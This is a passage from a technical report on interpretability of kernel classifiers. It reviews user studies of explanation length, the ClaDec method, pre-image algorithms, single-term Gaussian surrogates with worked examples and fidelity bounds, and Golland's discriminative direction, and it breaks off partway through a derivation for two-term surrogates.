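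### One kernel term against three conditions

Suppose a classifier reads handwritten digits from images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. One surrogate for the classifier's decision on whether an image shows a 7 is a single Gaussian kernel term, which scores the image by its similarity to one stored image z. Another is a rule with three conditions, such as "pixel 407 is above 120, pixel 350 is below 40 and pixel 512 is above 90".

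The kernel has one term and the rule has three, so counting terms favours the kernel. Counting bits favours the rule. The stored image takes 784 × 8 = 6,272 bits, while each condition in the rule takes about 19 (10 to name the pixel, 8 for the threshold and 1 for the direction), for a total of about 57. Yet most people could see at a glance that z looks like a 7, while hardly anybody could say what the rule describes. With loan records, the rule might be easier to understand, because three conditions on income, repayments and age are easy to follow.

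The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) reports a finding that people can readily interpret a model that uses no more than seven pieces of information, but it is hard to decide what counts as one piece. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory, where a familiar group counts as one item. Someone who recognises the three American agencies in the letters CIAFBINSA can remember them as three items instead of nine. An image of a 7 is probably one item to anyone who can read numbers.

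The mismatch affects simpler forms too. A weighted sum can represent the boundary y = x with two weights, but *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) notes that a decision tree breaks it into a multitude of rules that are as uninformative to a person as a neural network's weights. If the inputs are spread evenly over a square and the tree cuts it into 25 columns, the tree needs 49 tests to reduce disagreement to 1%. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) counts "decisions" the same way in surrogates of several forms, and those that contained any had from 2 to 671. One of its methods, GUIDE, often made no splits, but its single node still contained a regression equation that somebody would have to read.

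### What tests with people measure

| Test | Question about the loan classifier | What a right answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Will it approve this applicant? | The reader can work out an output from the explanation |
| What-if | Would it still approve if income fell by $500? | The reader can follow the effect of a change |
| Error spotting | Is this decision a mistake? | The reader can check the classifier against other knowledge |
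| Stated preference | Which explanation is easier to understand? | Nothing about understanding, only what the reader likes (there is no right answer) |

Prediction tests, also called forward simulation, are the most common of the objective tests in the studies below. With a surrogate, they mix two quantities. Suppose there are two classes, the surrogate agrees with the classifier on a share F of the test inputs, and the reader works out the surrogate's answer correctly with probability r, regardless of whether the surrogate is right. The reader then matches the classifier with probability

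rF + (1 − r)(1 − F).

Suppose a surrogate g agrees with the black box f on 90% of inputs (F = 0.90), and readers predict g's output correctly 95% of the time (r = 0.95). If the two kinds of error are independent, readers who rely on g will predict f correctly about 86% of the time. A low score on predicting f could therefore mean that g is confusing or that it is unfaithful to f. Asking readers to predict both g and f separates the two causes.

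### What controlled studies found

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by explaining a linear model with its own weights. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Each participant used a model with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and saw either its weights or only its predictions. On ordinary apartments both models gave the same rounded predictions, so only the presentation differed.

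In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature model's weights predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worst, behind even the people who saw no weights. People also followed the predictions of the two-feature model with visible weights no more closely than those of the eight-feature black box, although following them would have improved their estimates.

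Most surprisingly, participants who saw the model's weights corrected one of its large errors less than those who didn't. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The result held up in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices. Information overload seems the most likely cause. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual.

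*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested a different task and also found no benefit from brevity. The number of features in an explanation had no detectable effect on whether people could tell which model was more accurate (estimate 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06).

Lage and colleagues tested which kind of length in an explanation demands the most effort from the reader. They wrote sets of if-then rules about the food and medicine of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long over a question. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a given recommendation, or said whether a change in the inputs would change the result of that check.

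| Change to the rules | Effect on response time |
|---|---|
| One more line | about 1 second longer |
| One more term in each line's output | about 2 seconds longer |
| One more newly defined concept | about 6 seconds longer |
| Concepts written out inside the lines instead of defined separately | 8 to 13 seconds shorter |

Concepts had statistically clear effects in both domains, while lines and terms did in only one. The result in the last row goes against the usual advice to break reasoning into small named steps. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because people were told to put accuracy first and took extra time instead. What-if questions were harder than prediction questions and led to more errors, so a reader who does well on prediction may not be able to answer an applicant's "what if".

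Huysmans and colleagues compared forms directly in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). According to Lage and colleagues' summary, people doing a credit-scoring task preferred decision tables to the other forms and answered more accurately with them. *On Cognitive Preferences* reports that larger models in the same study led to less accurate answers, longer response times and lower confidence, though the pattern was weaker in some parts of the study. This finding is the best support here for using size as Ω, at least when comparing surrogates of the same form.

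The opposite can also happen when people judge explanations instead of using them. *On Cognitive Preferences* compares two machine-learned rules for identifying poisonous mushrooms. One has a single condition, a foul odour, and matches 2,160 mushrooms in the dataset. The other lists five properties, including a white veil and closely spaced gills, and matches 2,192. Neither matches any edible mushrooms. The paper argues that the longer rule looks more convincing, and it does describe the mushrooms more fully. The paper also cites medical experts who found rules more plausible after researchers added supporting factors that the rules didn't need. Such additions may make people more willing to accept an explanation without helping them predict anything.

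*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects understanding with fidelity in an experiment with 200 people. Participants saw curves that a simulated classifier had sorted by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. For one of the four groups, a heatmap marked that stretch correctly. For the other three, the researchers had shifted the heatmap so that it only partly overlapped the stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

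| Overlap with the right stretch | Average correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The study left it unclear whether the drop from 100% to 85% was real. At 70% and below, the heatmap was nearly useless. Even with a perfect heatmap, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 right, and 11 of those 23 named a wrong pattern or none. Prediction and explanation are evidently different skills, although some people may have found the pattern hard to put into words.

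People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 55% group, whose predictions were barely better than chance, 37% agreed that they understood how the classifier worked, compared with 59% in the 100% group. Users may therefore rate a surrogate as clear even when they have learned very little from it.

### ClaDec: trading familiarity against fidelity

These tests are too slow to run during fitting, so a method that trades understandability against fidelity needs an automatic measure of understandability. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022) uses familiarity. Its method, ClaDec, shows what information about an image a classifier retains at a given layer. It trains a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct an image X from the layer's outputs, producing an image X̂. If the reconstruction of a handbag keeps the shape but loses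 the texture, the layer has probably discarded the texture.

Decoders also blur images for reasons unrelated to the classifier. ClaDec therefore provides a third image for comparison, made by an autoencoder (a network trained only to compress and reconstruct images) of the same design. A difference from X counts as evidence about the classifier only if it is absent from the autoencoder's image.

The decoder minimises

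(1 − α) Σ (Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ)² + α · Loss(C(X̂), Y),

where C is the classifier, Y is the true class and α lies between 0 and 1. The first term rewards images that resemble the original, and the second rewards images that C classifies correctly. Schneider and Vlachos measure comprehensibility by the reconstruction error, on the assumption that people find familiar images easier to understand. For fidelity, they train a new classifier on the reconstructions and measure its accuracy. These are their results for clothing images and two classifier designs, VGG and ResNet.

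| α | VGG: reconstruction error | VGG: new classifier's accuracy | ResNet: reconstruction error | ResNet: new classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 88.2% | 12.2 | 89.8% |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 90.1% | 13.3 | 90.9% |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 90.3% | 34.5 | 91.1% |
| 1 | 285.5 | 90.3% | 416.5 | 91.2% |

For VGG, a compromise sacrifices very little by these measures. Raising α from 0 to 0.9 gains 1.9 of the 2.1 available percentage points of accuracy and increases the reconstruction error by only 11%. Raising it further to 1 adds almost no accuracy and makes the images unrecognisable.

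The measures are weaker than the curve suggests. Both the second loss term and the fidelity score use true labels, so they measure accuracy as this report defines it. When C mistakes a shirt for a dress, the loss pulls the reconstruction towards a shirt, which would hide the mistake. Replacing Y with C's prediction for X would fix the loss. The fidelity score is also oddly low at the classifier's last layer, even though that layer determines the decision. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the new classifier for ResNet did 12 points worse with reconstructions from that layer than with the autoencoder's images. The score seems to depend heavily on how much of the image survives, and a layer can discard most of the image while keeping everything that determines the decision.

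Familiarity is also a doubtful measure of how understandable an explanation is. Schneider and Vlachos acknowledge that an unmodified copy of the input would be easy to understand but would reveal nothing about the classifier. They asked 59 people to compare originals with reconstructions and judged only about 2% of the 295 written answers wrong, so non-experts could use the images. But they didn't vary α, so they didn't test whether a lower reconstruction error makes an explanation easier to understand. One participant could tell that a reconstruction showed a dress but couldn't identify the original, which suggests a typical-looking image can be clearer than a faithful copy.

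### What makes a single point readable

Similarly, the reader of a kernel surrogate with one term has to look at one point z and work out what the classifier responds to, so the reader needs to understand the features. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets. The researchers then trained random forests on five features chosen either for predictive value alone or for both predictive value and understandability. In a medical dataset for predicting who smokes, the second approach replaced serum creatinine and a liver enzyme with age and weight.

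Sixty people compared explanations based on the two sets of features. The estimated chance that a person preferred the more understandable set was 71.5% for the medical data and 64.5% for data on telephone customers. Another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time, and the differences were too small to be statistically significant. Choosing understandable features had almost no effect on accuracy. Limiting the medical model to five features probably reduced it more, since a forest with all 24 reached 83% accuracy (averaged over the two classes), against about 75% with either set of five.

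A point with few non-zero entries is quicker to read. If the inputs are word counts for news articles, a z with ten non-zero entries is a list of ten words, and some methods force most entries to zero. But the effect of a zero depends on the kernel. In the linear kernel xᵀz, a feature with zⱼ = 0 has no effect. In the Gaussian kernel, the squared distance Σ (xⱼ − zⱼ)² still includes xⱼ² for that feature. An article that contains all ten words can therefore get a low score because of its other words, which are not listed in z. For a Gaussian surrogate, the number of non-zero entries reflects how long the point takes to read but understates what a reader needs to predict the score.

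An input z is easier to understand if it resembles a real case, because the reader can draw on experience. A loan officer can picture an applicant with an income of $4,000 and repayments of $900, but not one with repayments of −$300. A simple measure of this resemblance is the distance from z to the nearest training input, which is zero if z is itself a training input.

A recognisable point can still mislead people about which images the kernel treats as similar to it. Suppose z is a handwritten 1, drawn as a vertical stroke three pixels wide on a background of zeros. If the stroke is shifted three pixels to the right, a person sees the same digit. The two strokes no longer overlap, so the squared distance between the images is 2‖z‖², while the squared distance from z to a blank image is only ‖z‖². The Gaussian kernel therefore gives the blank image a higher similarity to z than the shifted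 1. People who recognise the digit would confidently predict the opposite, and asking them whether they understood z would not reveal the problem.

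## Approximating a kernel classifier by one pre-image

For a support vector machine with 400 support vectors, the shortest surrogate of the same functional form has a single term:

g(x) = β·k(z, x) + b.

The approximation compares a new input x with one point z. If it matched the bank's classifier, the bank could describe its policy with one invented applicant, one weight and one constant.

To find the best z, we start from the machine's weight vector, Σ αᵢ Φ(xᵢ), usually written Ψ in papers on pre-images. The score is f(x) = h(x) + b, where h(x) = ΨᵀΦ(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x). An exact pre-image of Ψ is an input z with Φ(z) = Ψ. If one existed, h(x) would equal k(z, x) for every x, and this one term would replace all 400 in the sum with no loss of fidelity.

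### Why there is usually no exact pre-image

With the kernel (1 + xᵀz)², Ψ may not be the image of any input, even after rescaling. Suppose a machine has two support vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with weight 1. In the six feature-space coordinates given earlier, their images are (1, √2, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, √2, 0, 1, 0), so Ψ = (2, √2, √2, 1, 1, 0). Every image starts with a 1, so Ψ is not an image. The only multiple of Ψ that starts with a 1 is half of Ψ. Its second coordinate requires z₁ = 0.5, so its coordinate for z₁² would have to be 0.25, but it is 0.5. An input has only two coordinates and a feature vector has six, so almost no feature vector is the image of an input.

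With a Gaussian kernel the gap is wider, because the feature space has infinitely many dimensions. In *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces*, Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues describe this space as a space of functions. The image of x is a Gaussian bump centred at x, and the space contains every weighted sum of bumps, but only single bumps have pre-images. Honeine and Richard (2011) point out in *Preimage Problem in Kernel-Based Machine Learning* that a sum of Gaussians with different centres is never a single Gaussian. A Gaussian machine with two or more distinct support vectors therefore has no exact pre-image, even if the single bump can take any weight.

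Honeine and Richard describe the pre-image problem as ill-posed. A pre-image may not exist, and if one does, it may not be unique. For example, the points z and −z have the same image under the kernel (xᵀz)². A small change in Ψ may also cause a large change in the pre-image.

For some kernels, a formula recovers the pre-image whenever one exists. For example, if the kernel is (xᵀz)³ and Ψ = Φ(z), then h(eⱼ) = zⱼ³, where eⱼ is the input with a 1 in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere. The cube root of h(eⱼ) therefore gives coordinate j of z. Bakır, Weston and Schölkopf report in *Learning to Find Pre-Images* that this approach usually works less well in practice than approximate methods, because it assumes an exact pre-image, which usually doesn't exist.

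The linear kernel is the exception. Its feature space is the input space itself, so z = Σ αᵢxᵢ is always an exact pre-image.

### The best single term

Since we can't have Φ(z) = Ψ, we look for the multiple of an image that comes closest to Ψ. The squared distance expands to

‖Ψ − βΦ(z)‖² = ‖Ψ‖² − 2β·h(z) + β²·k(z, z).

For a fixed z this is a parabola in β, and its lowest point is at

β = h(z)/k(z, z).

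Substituting this value leaves a squared residual of

‖Ψ‖² − h(z)²/k(z, z).

The best z therefore maximises h(z)²/k(z, z). In *Kernel PCA speed-up*, Hoffmann (2005) reaches the same criterion by projecting the weight vector onto the line through Φ(z), and notes that the denominator is constant for radial kernels, which depend only on the distance between their arguments. For a Gaussian kernel the denominator is 1, so z is the point where |h| is largest, and β is h(z). For the loan classifier, z would be the applicant whose score is furthest from b in either direction.

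All of this can be done without the feature-space coordinates. The squared length ‖Ψ‖² is the double sum Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), and one term keeps a share of it equal to h(z)²/(k(z, z)·‖Ψ‖²). This share resembles R² but doesn't depend on any reference inputs.

Much of the literature fixes β at 1 because it deals with feature vectors that lie close to the image of some input. With a Gaussian kernel, fixing β at 1 means maximizing h rather than |h|. A classifier needs a free β because its Ψ can have any length and its most extreme score may be negative.

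Two one-dimensional examples show how much the result can vary. Both use k(x, z) = exp(−(x − z)²/2).

In the first example, the weights are +1 at 0 and +1 at 1, so ‖Ψ‖² = 2 + 2e^(−1/2) = 3.213. The two bumps overlap so much that h has a single peak, halfway between them at z = 0.5, where h(z) = 2e^(−1/8) = 1.765. One term at this peak captures 1.765²/3.213 = 97% of ‖Ψ‖². Because that share is of squared length, the residual is still 0.313 long, about 17% of the length of Ψ.

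In the second example, the weights are +1 at 0 and −1 at 3. A support vector machine trained on one positive example at 0 and one negative example at 3 computes this function up to a scale factor, with b = 0. Here ‖Ψ‖² = 2 − 2e^(−9/2) = 1.978. The function h is largest at z ≈ −0.03, just outside the interval between the examples, because the negative bump at 3 shifts the peak away from it. There h(z) = 0.989, and one term keeps 49.5% of ‖Ψ‖². The point z ≈ 3.03 with a negative β leaves the same residual, so by that measure one could explain the classifier equally well as "positive inputs resemble −0.03" or as "negative inputs resemble 3.03".

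Real support vector machines are closer to the second example. When b is free, as in the training objective in the first section, minimising over b makes the weights αᵢ sum to zero. Ψ is therefore a positive part minus a negative part of equal total weight, and a single Gaussian bump can represent only one of them.

The share of ‖Ψ‖² that one term can keep depends on how each class spreads out. Suppose one positive point has weight 1 and ten negative points have weight −0.1 each, with all the points far apart. Then ‖Ψ‖² is 1 + 10 × 0.1² = 1.1, and a term centred on the positive point keeps 1/1.1 ≈ 91% of it. If instead 400 support vectors have weights of equal size and hardly overlap, the best term keeps about 1/400 of ‖Ψ‖². One Gaussian term works well if one class is compact relative to the kernel width and the other is scattered around it.

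### Finding the point

We can find the peak of h from a plot in one dimension, but we need an algorithm when the input has 784 pixels. Researchers developed the main algorithms for a different task, removing noise from images with kernel PCA. Kernel PCA finds the directions in feature space along which a set of training images varies most. Projecting a noisy image onto these directions gives a feature vector, and an approximate pre-image of that vector should be a cleaner image.

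**Fixed-point iteration.** At a peak of |h| the gradient is zero. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖²/c), this means that Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, z)(xᵢ − z) = 0. Mika and colleagues, who build on Schölkopf, Knirsch and colleagues (1998), in *Fast approximation of support vector kernel expansions*, rearrange this condition into an update rule:

new z = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, z) xᵢ / Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, z).

We start from a guess, compute the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. In the first example, starting at 0 gives 0.38, 0.47, 0.49 and 0.50. Each new z is a weighted average of the support vectors, in which those near the previous z count most. With negative weights, z is no longer a true average and can fall outside the data, as −0.03 does. If the axis showed monthly repayments in thousands of dollars, −0.03 would mean a repayment of −$30.

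The iteration can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. For example, with weight 1 at 0 and weight 0.8 at 4, starting from 1 leads to a point very near 0, which keeps 61% of ‖Ψ‖². Starting from 3 leads to a point very near 4, which keeps only 39%, and the calculation doesn't show that a better point exists.

The iteration can also break down numerically, because its denominator, h(z), may be close to zero. Each update moves z by (c/2)·∇h(z)/h(z), so the steps become very large where h is small. In the second example, h is zero at 1.5. Starting at 1.49 sends z to −98.5, where both kernel values round to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, and the next update divides zero by zero. For a classifier with b near zero, inputs close to the decision boundary are the worst starting points, because h is small there. Mika and colleagues recommend restarting from another point.

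In *Input Space Regularization Stabilizes Pre-Images for Kernel PCA De-Noising*, Abrahamsen and Hansen measured how much the starting point matters. They took 400 noisy images of handwritten digits and ran the iteration for each from 40 randomly chosen training images. With a wide kernel the 40 results nearly coincided, but with a narrow one they lay far apart. To reduce this variation, they added a penalty λ‖z − x₀‖², which keeps z near the noisy image x₀. A classifier's weight vector has no corresponding input to use as x₀, but one could use a real training input instead. This would probably also make z easier to recognise, but it would increase the residual.

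Theory for the method came late, when Honeine (2024), in *Theoretical insights on the pre-image resolution in machine learning*, gave sufficient conditions for the problem to be convex or non-convex. Honeine also proves that the fixed-point iteration is both a Newton update, which uses curvature as well as slope, and a majorize-minimize algorithm. At each step, a majorize-minimize algorithm replaces the objective with a simpler function, here a quadratic, that equals the objective at the current point and is never below it. The algorithm then moves to the quadratic's lowest point, so no step can increase the objective.

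For a Gaussian kernel, such a quadratic is easy to construct when all the weights are positive. In that case, h is proportional to an estimate of the density of the support vectors, and the iteration is mean shift, a standard way to find the densest spots in a dataset. Honeine also draws this connection. When the weights have both signs, a step can lower h sharply. In the second example, the iteration jumps from 1.4 to −8.6, and h drops from 0.10 to practically zero. In exact arithmetic, the iteration recovers, and later steps approach −0.03. Even when every step improves h, the iteration may end at a local peak. In one dimension with the kernel used here, two equal positive weights produce one peak if they are at most 2 apart and two peaks if they are further apart.

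**Distance constraints.** Kwok and Tsang, in *The Pre-Image Problem in Kernel Methods*, avoid iteration altogether. Suppose Ψ has length 1 and really is the image of some z. Then h(xᵢ) = k(z, xᵢ) = exp(−dᵢ²/c), where dᵢ is the distance from z to the training input xᵢ. We can solve for that distance:

dᵢ² = −c·ln h(xᵢ).

We can locate z from its distances to several known points, as a satellite receiver finds its position. Kwok and Tsang use the ten training inputs nearest to Ψ in feature space. When no point satisfies all the distances, they find a least-squares fit using only linear algebra. Their method needs no starting point and can't get stuck on a local peak.

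In the first example, with Ψ rescaled to length 1, the method puts z 0.47 from both support vectors. No point on the line is 0.47 from both, since they are 1 apart, but the compromise is 0.5, which is correct. In the second example, the rescaled h is 0.70 at the positive support vector and −0.70 at the negative one. A negative number has no logarithm, so the method gives no distance to the negative one. Restricting the method to near neighbours usually avoids this, because the inputs nearest to Ψ are those with the highest h. But the compromise no longer minimises the residual, so it may miss the best point even when every distance exists.

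Kwok and Tsang tested their distance method on noisy digits, using 300 training images per digit and a noise variance of 0.25. It raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.3 to 6.4 decibels, while the fixed-point iteration raised it to 5.9. With a cubic polynomial kernel, the distance method reached 5.4 decibels, but the corresponding iteration failed to converge even after repeated restarts. Kwok and Tsang warn that pre-images, at least those of cluster centres, may fall outside the data. Abrahamsen and Hansen found that the distance method's errors also varied widely when the kernel was narrow.

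Bakır and colleagues learn a map from feature space back to inputs. Since the pre-image of Φ(xᵢ) is known to be xᵢ for every training input, they describe each Φ(xᵢ) by its coordinates along the kernel PCA directions and fit a regression that predicts xᵢ from those coordinates. After training, each new pre-image takes one evaluation of the regression. With suitable learners, the approach also works for inputs such as strings of letters, where gradient-based methods don't apply.

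In the digit experiment, the learned map had a mean squared error of 29.2, compared with 31.6 for a numerical search for the minimum. Ordinary linear PCA had a lower error, 13.8, but its images looked worse, so a smaller squared distance does not guarantee a more readable result.

The learned map is least suitable for the task considered here, because the regression is trained only on images of real inputs, and a classifier's Ψ is a linear combination that may lie far from all of them. Bakır and colleagues give this as a case where the method can fail. In their preliminary experiments, the method seemed inferior to the classical ways of constructing a reduced set, which is a small set of points that replaces a machine's support vectors and, here, has a single weighted pre-image as its only member.

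The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to most of the evidence for these methods. Honeine and Richard used three of them to restore ten noisy digits. The fixed-point iteration took up to an hour for 10,000 iterations and gave unsuitable results, while the distance method took five minutes and gave realistic digits. The "conformal" method, which is designed to preserve inner products, gave the best results and was the fastest, at 1.5 seconds. But with very little regularisation, its formula reduces to z = Σ αᵢxᵢ, whatever the kernel. In denoising, this sum can be a sensible average because the weights favour training images similar to the noisy one. In the second example it gives −3, which keeps 0.006% of ‖Ψ‖². In *Comparative Analysis in Pre-image Algorithms of Kernel PCA*, Czaja and Ji (2026) also studied denoising and obtained better reconstructions with a neural network than with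 the classical algorithms.

For a Gaussian classifier, a direct search is probably the safest course: compute |h| at every training input, start the fixed-point iteration from the most extreme ones, and keep the best result. Even without the iteration, the most extreme support vector comes with a guarantee. Because ‖Ψ‖² = Σ αᵢ h(xᵢ), it can't exceed Σ|αᵢ| times the largest |h(xᵢ)|. The best support vector therefore keeps at least

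‖Ψ‖² / (Σ|αᵢ|)²

of the squared length. For the two examples this bound is 80% and 49.4%, and in both the best support vector attains it exactly. In the second example, choosing the real input 0 over the constructed −0.03 costs a tenth of a percentage point. In the first, it costs 17 points. A loan officer who would rather see a real applicant than an invented one can therefore find out the price in advance.

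### What one term can express

Whichever method finds z, the kernel determines the shape of the region that one term can mark as positive.

| Kernel | Surrogate | Inputs with a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| xᵀz | β·xᵀz + b | A half-space, on one side of a flat boundary |
| exp(−‖x − z‖²/c) | β·exp(−‖x − z‖²/c) + b | A ball around z if β > 0 > b, or everything outside a ball if β < 0 < b |
| (xᵀz)² | β·(xᵀz)² + b | A slab between two parallel planes if β < 0 < b, or everything outside it if β > 0 > b |

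With the linear kernel, the surrogate is exact, but z isn't a typical input. For the score "income minus three times repayments minus $1,000", z is (1, −3), which is a list of weights, not an applicant who earns $1 and repays −$3.

With the Gaussian kernel, the radius of the ball is √(c·ln(−β/b)), provided that |b| is smaller than |β|. If |b| is larger, or if β and b have the same sign, the surrogate gives every input the same label. A ball is easy to describe ("approve applicants who resemble this one") but often makes poor policy. A lender using it would decline an applicant who earns far more than z and repays far less, because that applicant doesn't resemble z. Approving everyone outside a ball around a typical defaulter would avoid this, but the lender would then also approve people who repay more than they earn, if they differ enough from that defaulter.

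For (xᵀz)², the slab is centred on the origin, since x and −x always get the same score. An advantage of this kernel, which Bakır and colleagues mention, is that solving an eigenvalue problem gives the best z. Let M = Σ αᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, so that h(z) = zᵀMz. Since k(z, z) = ‖z‖⁴, the best z maximises (zᵀMz)²/‖z‖⁴. It is the eigenvector of M whose eigenvalue λ₁ is largest in absolute value, and standard software finds it without getting stuck at a local maximum. This one term keeps a share λ₁²/Σλⱼ² of ‖Ψ‖². If the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, the share is 90%. If they are equal, as they are when the true boundary is a circle around the origin, every direction is equally good and one term keeps only half, whereas the Gaussian kernel could express that circle with one term.

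### Where the labels must agree

A small residual in feature space limits how far the surrogate's scores can be from the classifier's. Let r = Ψ − βΦ(z) be the residual vector, and give the surrogate the same b as the classifier. The two scores then differ by f(x) − g(x) = rᵀΦ(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the inner product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths, and the length of Φ(x) is √k(x, x). So

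|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ‖r‖·√k(x, x).

For any input x, if |f(x)| = |h(x) + b| exceeds the right-hand side, g(x) must have the same sign as f(x), so the labels agree. Label agreement measured on reference inputs, however high, does not guarantee agreement on inputs outside the sample.

Suppose the first example has b = −1. The classifier is then positive between −0.72 and 1.72, and the surrogate, 1.765·exp(−(x − 0.5)²/2) − 1, is positive between −0.57 and 1.57. The residual r has norm 0.313 and k(x, x) = 1, so the labels must agree wherever the classifier's score is more than 0.313 from zero. This is true everywhere except in two strips, from −1.06 to −0.38 and from 1.38 to 2.06. The labels differ on less than a quarter of the strips' total width. The guarantee is conservative because it covers the worst case, an input whose image points in exactly the direction of r, and such an input may not exist.

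In the second example, the guarantee applies to no input, because the residual has length 0.999 and the classifier's score never exceeds 0.989 in absolute value. With a Gaussian kernel and b = 0, the score with the largest absolute value is h(z), and the residual's squared length is ‖Ψ‖² − h(z)². The guarantee therefore applies somewhere only if h(z)² is greater than ‖Ψ‖² − h(z)², so the term must keep more than half of ‖Ψ‖². Here it keeps 49.5%, which is why the residual's length and the largest score are so close.

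The surrogate in the second example really is bad. With b = 0 it is a positive bump, so it labels every input positive, while the classifier is positive only below 1.5. Setting b = −0.307 puts a boundary of the surrogate at 1.5, but its positive region is a ball, which in one dimension is an interval. This interval is centred on −0.03, so its other end is at −1.56, and the surrogate wrongly labels everything below that as negative. The guarantee also still covers nothing, because it would now need |f(x)| to exceed the residual norm plus the change in b.

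How much this matters depends on the input distribution. The table compares three surrogates on inputs from an equal mixture of the normal distributions N(0, 1) and N(3, 1), and on inputs spread evenly between −5 and 5.

| Surrogate | Share of ‖Ψ‖² kept | Positive region | Agreement, mixture | Agreement, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = −0.03, same b | 49.5% | Everywhere | 50.0% | 65.0% |
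| z = −0.03, b reset | 49.5% | −1.56 to 1.5 | 97.0% | 65.6% |
| z = −3, b reset | 0.006% | −7.5 to 1.5 | Over 99.9% | 100% |

Resetting b turns a useless surrogate into a good one on the mixture, because only 3% of inputs there fall below −1.56. On evenly spread inputs, the reset surrogate is barely better than labelling every input positive.

The last row uses the point from the conformal formula, z = −3. It keeps almost none of ‖Ψ‖², yet after b is reset, g labels both sets of inputs almost perfectly. The ball around −3 needs a radius of 4.5 to reach 1.5, so its other end lies where inputs hardly ever occur. Moving z further left would make the ball even more like a half-line. The residual measures how well g reproduces the scores, so minimising it can select the wrong point if only the labels matter. Still, −3 is hard to interpret because it lies well away from both classes, and "positive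 inputs are those within 4.5 of −3" is a roundabout way to say "below 1.5". A linear surrogate describes a nearly flat boundary better than any Gaussian one.

### Explaining by a change to the input

A single point shows the classifier's most extreme input, but not which differences between inputs change the decision. Golland's *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers* explains a kernel classifier through those differences. For a given input, the discriminative direction is the small change that moves it towards the other class with as little irrelevant change as possible.

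Movement of Φ(x) at right angles to Ψ is irrelevant because the score f(x) depends only on how far Φ(x) extends along Ψ. Ideally we would move Φ(x) straight along Ψ, but the resulting feature vector usually has no pre-image. Golland therefore considers all changes dx of a fixed small length and chooses the one that moves Φ(x) least at right angles to Ψ.

In general, this requires finding the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that depends on x. For a Gaussian kernel, the best direction is the gradient of f, because all changes of the same small length move the image equally far, and minimizing the irrelevant part of the movement therefore maximizes the part along Ψ. The linear kernel also gives the gradient, and in that case the movement has no irrelevant part. For the loan score above, the direction is (1, −3) for every applicant, so each extra $100 of income goes with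 $300 less in repayments.

Unlike the search for a pre-image, computing the discriminative direction involves no local peaks and needs no starting point. It also explains a different part of the classifier. The gradient is zero at the Gaussian pre-image z, so the direction disappears there. Golland advises computing the direction for inputs near the boundary, in particular the support vectors, because these inputs show how the classes differ. In the second example, 48% of the squared movement of the image lies along Ψ at the boundary (1.5), but less than 0.1% does at the positive example (0).

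Golland developed the method to study the shape of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, in people with schizophrenia. A Gaussian classifier learned to separate patients from healthy volunteers using the positions of points on the surface of the hippocampus, taken from brain scans. Golland coloured the surface of individual shapes to show which parts would move inwards or outwards along the discriminative direction. For the first support vector in each group, the changes were very similar but opposite in sign, and the main change was in the rounded "head" of the hippocampus. The changes for the next four support vectors in each group were virtually the same.

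That agreement matters because the direction is a local explanation and could differ for every input. In a two-dimensional test, Golland compared linear, quadratic and Gaussian classifiers trained on the same points. Their directions agreed where there was enough data to locate the boundary reliably and differed where the boundary depended mostly on the choice of kernel. When the directions at many support vectors coincide, one picture can describe most of the boundary, and a medical researcher can probably learn more from it than from a single extreme hippocampus. But a direction doesn't assign labels, so an auditor can't compute its label agreement with the classifier, or use it to predict a decision without also knowing how far the input is from the boundary.

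## Using a few pre-images instead of one

A single Gaussian term can describe the applicants who repay or the applicants who default, but not both. A surrogate with m terms,

g(x) = β₁k(z₁, x) + … + βₘk(zₘ, x) + b,

can describe both, and if m is small, a person can still look at every point.

Two terms are enough to remove the worst fault of one. Let the kernel be Gaussian, with b = 0, β₁ positive and β₂ negative. Then g(x) is positive when β₁·exp(−‖x − z₁‖²/c) is larger than |β₂|·exp(−‖x − z₂‖²/c). Taking logarithms turns this into

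‖x − z₂‖² − ‖x − z₁‖² > c·ln(|β₂|/β₁).

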